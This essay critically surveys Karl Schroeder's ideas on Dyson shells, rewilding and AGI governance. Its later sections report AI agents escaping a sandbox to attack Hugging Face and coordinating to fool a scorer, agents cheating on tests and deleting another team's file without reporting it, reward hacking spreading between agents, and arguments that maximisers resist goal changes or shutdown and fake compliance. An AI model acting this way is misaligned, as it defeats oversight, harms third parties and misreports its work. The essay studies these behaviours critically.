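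A civilization could try to hide its waste heat by storing energy for a while or beaming it in a direction where nobody is looking. It could also run its shell colder, which moves the glow to longer wavelengths, but a colder shell must be much larger. A complete shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating from its outer surface, would be about 390 kelvin (roughly 120°C). Temperature falls with the square root of the radius, so a shell at 39 kelvin would need 100 times the radius and 10,000 times the surface area.

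Schroeder wrote of machines approaching "the thermodynamic equilibria of their environment". Taken literally, this would leave the machines unable to function, since nothing in equilibrium with its surroundings can do work. *Stapledon's Hawk* (2022), a Centauri Dreams blog post about Schroeder's essay and its ancestors in science fiction, raises the question of whether a civilization without waste heat would have to be manipulating the laws of thermodynamics.

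I think a better version of the idea is available, though, and the wetland already contains it.

Sunlight that falls on a wetland turns into heat whether or not the wetland is cleaning a city's water. A civilization that lived entirely on energy flows like this would add nothing to the heat its planet gives off, and from far away it would look like a planet with life on it. But it would be invisible because it used little energy, however efficiently it used that energy. The Earth intercepts slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a complete Dyson shell would supply more than two billion times as much power, and an efficient civilization could do far more with that than with a planet's share.

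Rewilding therefore depends on restraint by nearly every civilization. Wiley had already made a harsh version of this objection against Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, who proposed in 2009 that fast-growing civilizations burn out and only slow-growing ones last. They cited the Kung San of the Kalahari as a society that grows slowly and endures. Wiley replied that expanding societies, not the Kung San, inherited the Earth. If one civilization in a thousand takes over whole stars, we should expect to see that one. Schroeder could say that a technological stalemate would protect the restrained majority from that civilization, but the stalemate would not keep it away from stars nobody was using.

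### The searches since 2011

Schroeder wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had made a comprehensive search for things like Dyson shells, which was roughly fair. Richard Carrigan had examined 11,000 infrared sources two years earlier and found only a few weak candidates, but his data came from a satellite with poor resolution. A newer satellite, WISE, was about a thousand times more sensitive, and astronomers have since used its data for much larger searches.

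Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in the third paper of the Ĝ series, surveyed about 100,000 galaxies for signs that a civilization had taken over most of a galaxy's stars. No galaxy was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty, including the merging pair Arp 220, were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with a figure above 50%, but dust warmed by stars can produce the same glow. The survey is good evidence against civilizations that use nearly all of their galaxy's starlight, but much weaker evidence against those that use a fifth of it.

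The main search for Dyson shells in our Galaxy is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. Its first paper, in 2022, covered more than 100 million stars and found that, in the most favourable case, at most about 1 in 100,000 could have a partial shell. In the second, *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues started with about 5 million objects within 1,000 light years. Around 320,000 had usable detections at the two longest WISE wavelengths, and about 11,000 of these matched a model of a star with a shell. After removing young stars in dust clouds, noisy data and blended images, the team had seven candidates left, all small red stars with excess infrared light that was hard to explain.

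Background galaxies are probably the explanation. Radio astronomers found emission near several candidates, which is rare for such stars but normal for a galaxy with an active black hole. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then observed two candidates without radio detections with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from the star, far too close for WISE to separate them. A Dyson shell would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across. The team considers it entirely possible that similar galaxies account for all seven candidates.

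They also worked out why the earlier paper had expected so little contamination. It had applied the odds of a chance alignment only to stars that WISE detected at long wavelengths, but some of those stars were on the list because a galaxy behind them made them look bright.

The sky is still silent, and that silence is stronger evidence against visible builders than it was in 2011, but the evidence is limited. Suazo and colleagues modelled only shells that cover at least a tenth of a star and have temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvin, so they could easily have missed a smaller or colder one. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) explains that infrared results tend to be ambiguous because waste heat looks so much like dust. Even a much better search would not settle Schroeder's question. If the chance of silence with visible builders present fell from 0.1 to 0.01,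 the probability that they exist would drop to about 0.005 in the equal-odds case, while the probabilities of an empty galaxy and an invisible population would each rise to just under 0.5.

### What others did with the idea

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology as having its own tendencies, discussed the essay in *Undetectable Technology*, published in The Technium. He took it to mean that technology tends to become natural on a planetary scale, and said he had not quite reached that conclusion in his own book. Milan Ćirković discussed Schroeder at length in *The Great Silence*, his 2018 survey of solutions to the Fermi paradox.

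Likavčan (2025) makes the most developed academic use of Schroeder's law in *The Grass of the Universe*, combining it with Haqq-Misra and Baum's proposal. He argues that the "technosphere", the planet-wide layer of human technology, is temporary, and that successful technospheres fold back into biospheres. He calls this a speculative corollary that still needs theoretical support and evidence. He also reports that Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett quoted Schroeder in a 2022 paper on civilizations that give up unlimited growth, a change they call "homeostatic awakening". They thought such civilizations might be difficult or impossible to detect. Their idea is stronger than Schroeder's own version of rewilding because it is closer to the version based on restraint than to his, which is based on efficiency.

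One of Likavčan's examples counts against the idea that nature produces no waste. When cyanobacteria began to photosynthesize, they released oxygen, which poisoned much of the life around them and caused a mass extinction. The survivors adapted, and some came to use the oxygen. Nature produces waste on a huge scale, and astronomers look for oxygen in a planet's atmosphere as one sign of life. A rewilded planet might therefore be quite easy to notice, but we would take it for an ordinary living one. Schroeder's scenario has at least one testable consequence, which is that living planets should be reasonably common, although finding them would not reveal whether anyone was running them.

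Others disagree about where technology is heading. Ćirković thinks Dyson shells are a better route to sustainability than avoiding growth. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) argues that technology can spread far beyond the place and time of its origin, which biology generally can't do, so its traces could be more abundant, longer-lived and easier to detect than those of life. *Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (2020) reaches the same conclusion as Schroeder by rewording the same law of Clarke's, but makes an exception for civilizations that still want to talk to less advanced ones, which would set up obviously artificial beacons.

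### One lens among many

When Danaylov interviewed him in May 2012, Schroeder thought the singularity improbable but showed little interest in refuting it. He mainly complained that the idea had become old: "You have to keep moving forward." He advised people to use the singularity as one lens and to develop others. Foresight consultants work this way, testing plans against several futures without betting on one. Singularity Weblog's *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* says the advice shattered Danaylov's single-model worldview. It is good advice for somebody who has only one model, but it gives no way to decide how much weight each lens deserves, and an improbable but disastrous future may deserve quite a lot.

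In *Me on Singularity Weblog*, Schroeder warned that he had little chance to develop his ideas in the interview and that much of it "may sound like gibberish". He wanted to write a book about rewilding and the technological maximum, but only if somebody paid him.

The interview also covered transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits and perhaps become posthuman (so different in abilities or nature that "human" no longer fits). Danaylov's written summary lists "trans-lionism" and "trans-dogism" among Schroeder's concepts but doesn't explain them. The most likely reading is that they are jokes about whose ideals we are extending. A lion that wanted to go beyond its limits might ask for bigger teeth, and a dog for a better nose. By the same reasoning, people who value intelligence imagine a posthuman with more of it, and people from an industrial civilization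 imagine a computer the size of a solar system.

If that is the joke, it fits rewilding well, since Schroeder's advanced civilizations don't look like larger versions of ours. It is a better criticism of confident descriptions of posthumans than of transhumanism itself. The wish to avoid disease or live longer may be parochial, but people can still have good reasons for it. Unlike the lion, they can also notice that their ideals are narrow and change them.

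## Artificial general intelligence as a question of power (2019 to 2026)

In his later essays, Schroeder argues that people who fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the range and flexibility of a human mind, judge the future by their own kind of strength, much like the lion that wants bigger teeth. He thinks they really fear a copy of human power, and that they would do better to worry about the humans who hold that power now.

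Schroeder made this case in *Dragged into the AI hype cycle*, an essay for his newsletter Unapocalyptic, probably written in 2023. The newsletter was about three years old in June 2026, according to Reletter's directory entry *Unapocalyptic*, and the essay treats the public panic over AGI as new. He wrote it reluctantly. The panic reminded him of the unfulfilled 1990s fear that self-copying nanomachines, known as "grey goo", would eat the world.

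Schroeder claims no technical expertise in AI, but says he can recognise a myth presented as an argument because he writes myths for a living. He sees the AI that relentlessly follows one instruction as the Sorcerer's Apprentice's broom, or the golem. He sees AGI as the devil, or as one of the Greek or Norse gods, with human failings and far more than human power.

The resemblance to myth is real, but we can't learn much from it. A flood forecast resembles the story of Noah, and we still have to check the river to know whether the forecast is right. The grey goo prediction was never tested, because nobody built the nanomachines, whereas several companies are trying to build AGI. Schroeder's own picture of an AGI "down in the mud with the kids and the dogs", working out who it is, also has a myth behind it, the story of Pinocchio.

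Schroeder's better point is that we fear a mind with our power and no government over it, not one that is merely strange. Ravens and octopuses have minds unlike ours, and nobody is afraid of them. Most people who worry about AI risk would agree with his point.

### Two theories of mind

Schroeder then contrasts two accounts of thinking. In the first, which he traces to analytic philosophy and classical economics, a thinking being is a utility maximiser, an agent that always acts to increase one fixed measure of value. The usual example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Schroeder objects that intelligence includes understanding the wider context of one's goals and adjusting to it, which this AI never does.

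The second account is enactivism, the embodied view of thinking behind the Mighty Brick. Schroeder starts with a bacterium swimming toward glucose. It has to maintain a boundary between itself and the water, so some things in the water matter to it and others don't. He calls this "sense-making" and says that thought is a refined form of it. To survive, a creature may have to change itself as well as its surroundings, so creature and environment shape each other. He anticipates the objection that this makes survival the ultimate utility function, and answers that the thing trying to survive isn't fixed either.

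Some enactivists add that thinking extends beyond the body, as with the baseball player's partial program. Schroeder does some of his thinking on his phone. An AGI might likewise do some of its thinking in communications protocols, company structures and the minds of people it needs to influence. He concludes that nobody can govern or even identify AGI as a separate object, and that the real problem is governance in general.

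An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. An inspector who studied only one agent would have missed most of this activity.

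But the conclusion goes too far. Courts hold drivers responsible even though traffic is a system, and a company that trains a very large model still does it in particular buildings, on chips that people can count. Even if the AI is only one of many points of intervention, it may be the best one.

It isn't clear that software fits the theory, either. Bownds (2026) summarises an Aeon essay by David Colaço and Philipp Haueis, which criticises most models of the mind for leaving out metabolism. A brain runs on about 20 watts and must constantly supply itself with energy, repair itself and clear its waste. A language model does none of this. The company that runs it supplies the electricity, and must earn enough to keep itself and the servers going. This arguably helps Schroeder, because the living half of the pair would then be a business.

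### The wealth extraction machine

If an AGI and its environment shape each other, the environment matters a great deal, and Schroeder expects billionaires to supply it. He cites an estimate that $5.2 trillion was passing from the people who made it to an "idle billionaire class". An AGI that developed in that class's server farms could become the "ultimate wealth extraction machine" by adapting to them, without having a hostile goal. One commenter under the essay went further and said that limited liability corporations and hedge funds are already soulless maximisers, which run on people instead of silicon.

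Schroeder proposes two remedies. One is to rein in the billionaires, though he doesn't say how. The other is open-source AGI, a conscious equivalent of the free operating system Linux, "owned by no one and beholden to no one". He wants it to have its own ambitions because he thinks the alternative is an AGI that serves the extraction.

The second remedy, open source, is doubtful by his own theory. If an AGI's environment determines what it becomes, a free copy in a hedge fund's data centre will become a hedge fund's AGI. Everyone would have the same design, as at the technological maximum, but some would still have more servers than others. Linux is a discouraging precedent, since Amazon and Google run much of their business on it.

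He hopes instead for an AGI whose other half is "all of fractious humanity" and the rest of life on Earth. He says this idea became the core of his novel *Stealing Worlds* (2019). Cory Doctorow's review for Boing Boing, *Karl Schroeder's "Stealing Worlds"* (2019), describes the novel's near future, in which automation has replaced ever more people and ever more of the planet is becoming uninhabitable. The heroine, Sura, hides in the alternative economy of augmented-reality games. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Stealing Worlds* (2019), the games turn out to be a way of organising cooperation and reallocating resources, and Sura holds the key to the new order's success or corruption.

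The novel also has "deodands", AIs that take themselves to be natural systems such as forests and act in those systems' interests. They work on the same idea as the Mighty Brick, but with a better choice of object. Schroeder has tried to apply the idea outside fiction. In a 2022 conference conversation with Matt Devost, transcribed in OODA Loop's *Matt Devost and Karl Schroeder Discuss the Future of Exponential Innovation* (2023), he discussed his continuing Deodands project and his work with a design company on building a system from the book. The deodands are at least a definite proposal about whose interests an AI should serve. The proposal assumes that someone can make an AI identify with a forest and keep it that way, which is more or less the alignment problem.

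### The reply from AI risk

In the essay, Schroeder calls the question of what an AGI might want a red herring. He already held much the same view of AI in general in his second interview with Danaylov, who blogs as Socrates (2020). The main writers on AI risk think that what an AGI wants is the whole question.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would deny that intelligence leads a mind to adjust its goals. In a 2012 paper, he proposed the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant paperclip maximiser would understand that its makers only wanted some paperclips, but that wouldn't change its goal. Similarly, people use contraception even though they know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants.

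Schroeder could answer that real minds change their goals, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent will usually try not to. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it is on course to make 1,000. Its owner offers an upgrade that would make it ten times as productive but change its goal to making stamps. The machine would refuse because, judged by its current goal, making no paperclips is worse than making 1,000.

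Now suppose the owner will switch the maximiser off unless it accepts a different change, one that would make it care partly about people and produce only 300 paperclips. It accepts, because if it were switched off it would make none. It might also pretend to accept, which would let it give up fewer paperclips. So Schroeder's coevolution can work even on a strict maximiser, but only while people are strong enough to insist on the change.

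Omohundro and Bostrom also argued that nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to gain power. Money, computers and staying switched on are useful whether the goal is making paperclips or curing cancer, so an AGI could become dangerous even if no billionaires corrupted it. Enactivism seems to increase this danger, because Schroeder's AGI has self-preservation built in as the thing that makes it a mind, while Omohundro had to derive self-preservation from goals such as making paperclips.

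The most recent version of the reply relies little on utility functions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow modern AIs instead of designing them, and that training leaves an AI with a mix of drives nobody chose. This is fairly close to Schroeder's prediction that AGI will be "an assemblage of ambitions and doubts". Bownds (2026) reposted an essay by Benjamin Bratton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, who think the next intelligence explosion will be social and point out that many of the best agents already divide their work among several models. Schroeder thinks we need not fear an AGI with mixed drives if it grows up among us, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill us, because very few of the possible mixes include caring about people.

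The main question is whether a mind that changes along with us would change in our favour. Coevolution does not guarantee this, since it produced tapeworms and leopards as well as bees. It also takes time. Many of the large animals that evolved alongside people in Africa survived. In Australia and the Americas, where people arrived suddenly, most large animals died out, although scientists still argue over how much of that was due to the climate. AI developers release new models every few months, and legislatures act much more slowly. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* uses ideas from evolutionary biology and game theory to examine the premise that worried experts share, that AGI would probably use its power against human welfare. These seem like the right tools, and Schroeder's essay would have been stronger if he had used them.

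### Agents that know the rules

We can now check part of this on real systems. If intelligence brings an understanding of context, and that understanding leads agents to adjust their behavior, then capable agents should respect the evident purpose of a task even when they could get credit without doing it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

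| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The top of the table is encouraging for Schroeder, because some of the most capable agents almost never behaved like the Sorcerer's Apprentice in these tests. But Google's Gemini 4 models are also among the strongest available and cheat far more than Astra, so capability can't be the whole explanation. Differences in training probably matter a lot. The figures are also rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The open-weight models, which are the nearest thing we have to Schroeder's ownerless AGI, all did worse than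 the leading closed ones.

A low rate also doesn't show why an agent behaved well, so it helps to look at agents that cheat. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, checked models' cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules. It had not prompted any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Plain instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that explicit bans and a threat of failure cut cheating across 22 models from 33.0% to 8.5%. This is Bostrom's distinction on a small scale, since the models understood the context but did not adjust to it.

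The evidence is more favourable to the enactive half of the argument. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing that a teammate had, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The behaviour also carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone's work, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

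An agent's surroundings can therefore greatly change what it does. But these agents picked up cheating, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. An AGI whose environment was all of fractious humanity would see a great many cheats, some of them very successful.

### Gould's wall

In *My Library*, Schroeder (April 2026) made a different argument, that every story about AI outsmarting or replacing us depends on an unstated equation, "smarter = better". He credited the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1996 book *Full House* with an answer that "upsets the whole applecart".

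Gould argues that life has become more complex on average without anything pushing it in that direction. Nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own, and life started near that minimum. If lineages then change at random, becoming simpler as often as they become more complex, the average still rises because complexity can't fall below the minimum. Bacteria have always been the most common form of life.

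A small model shows the effect. A lineage starts at 0, with a wall just below it. At each step, a coin flip moves it up one for heads or down one for tails, but it stays put if the wall is in the way. After 100 steps the average position is about 7.5, but the most common is still 0, at 8.0%, followed by 1 and 2 at 7.8% each. After 400 steps the average is about 15.5, and 0 is still the most common position.

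This argument works well against the belief that evolution was aiming at us. It applies poorly to AI, because AI development isn't random. Developers test their models, keep the better ones and spend billions of dollars on improving them further. Even a slight bias changes the result, as the right-hand column shows for the same walk with a 60% chance of moving up.

| After 100 steps | 50% chance of moving up | 60% chance of moving up |
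|---|---|---|
| Average position | 7.5 | 22 |
| Share at 0 | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| Share at 20 or above | 4.6% | 60% |

The argument has another problem even without any bias. Out of 1,000 lineages on the fair walk, the highest would typically reach about 33, and that lineage may matter more than the other 999. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking makes the usual point about intelligence, that humans go to the Moon and chimps don't, and chimps don't control the planet. Schroeder himself illustrates this by writing that more than 90% of land animals are our livestock or pets. (This is roughly right by weight for mammals other than humans, but most land animals are insects.) Our success has hardly affected bacteria, but it has affected wild mammals, which we resemble much more.

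"Better" is also the wrong word for what people fear. People can worry about a superintelligence just because it would be more powerful than we are for a while, even if they don't think it would be an improvement or last as long as bacteria.

### Standing, and who decides

Around March 2026, Schroeder published a post called *Alien Politics*. In its subtitle, he says we shouldn't worry about AGI or superintelligent AI and should instead design a political system "that gives standing to the incomprehensible". Such a system would presumably give standing to an AI that had achieved thalience.

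New Zealand set a loose precedent in 2017 when it made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to speak for it. This works because people can tell roughly what is good for a river, and because the river has no plans of its own. Guardians of an incomprehensible mind would not know what to ask for, and if the mind could speak for itself, they could not be sure it was telling the truth. Legal standing also exists mainly to protect the weak from the strong, and a superintelligence might be the stronger party. Still, a constitution can give someone rights and limit their power at the same time, so people could design such a system without giving up their concerns about superintelligence.

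In May, Schroeder (2026) took up the question of who gets to count as an agent, in *Where Do You Make the Cut?* He borrows the French philosopher Alain Badiou's idea of an Event, which is something for which we have no word and no law. A fire is a crisis but not an Event, because we know what fires are. Schroeder thinks AI decision-making is an Event, because categories such as "employee", "applicant" and "person" come from a world in which humans made the important decisions about other humans. He thinks whoever owns the terms of an argument wins it, so he sees a danger that systems we don't control will come to define what is a person and what is a thing.

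His best example is the treatment of Indigenous knowledge as data. Many Indigenous communities regard their knowledge of salmon, for instance, as part of a relationship that outsiders can join but can't extract knowledge from. Scientists record the knowledge as "data", train a model on it and then claim authority over the rivers those communities have managed for generations. The two sides can't properly negotiate, because a community that accepts the word "data" has already conceded that its knowledge can be extracted.

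His other evidence is weaker. He describes the European Union's AI Act as a process for evaluating risks that doesn't say what the risks are, but the Act bans specific practices, such as social scoring, and classifies software for screening job applicants as high-risk. He also cites the World Economic Forum as forecasting that AI will eliminate 92 million jobs by 2030 and create 78 million. The Forum's 2025 report forecast 170 million new jobs, for a net gain of 78 million, and its figures cover all causes of change, not only AI.

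Old categories sometimes work better than Schroeder expects. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

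That case illustrates Schroeder's question well, but it is awkward for *Alien Politics*. The airline, the more powerful party, wanted the machine to count as an agent, and the customer won because the machine didn't. If the law gave standing to artificial minds, it would also have to keep their owners liable, or an airline might win a similar case.
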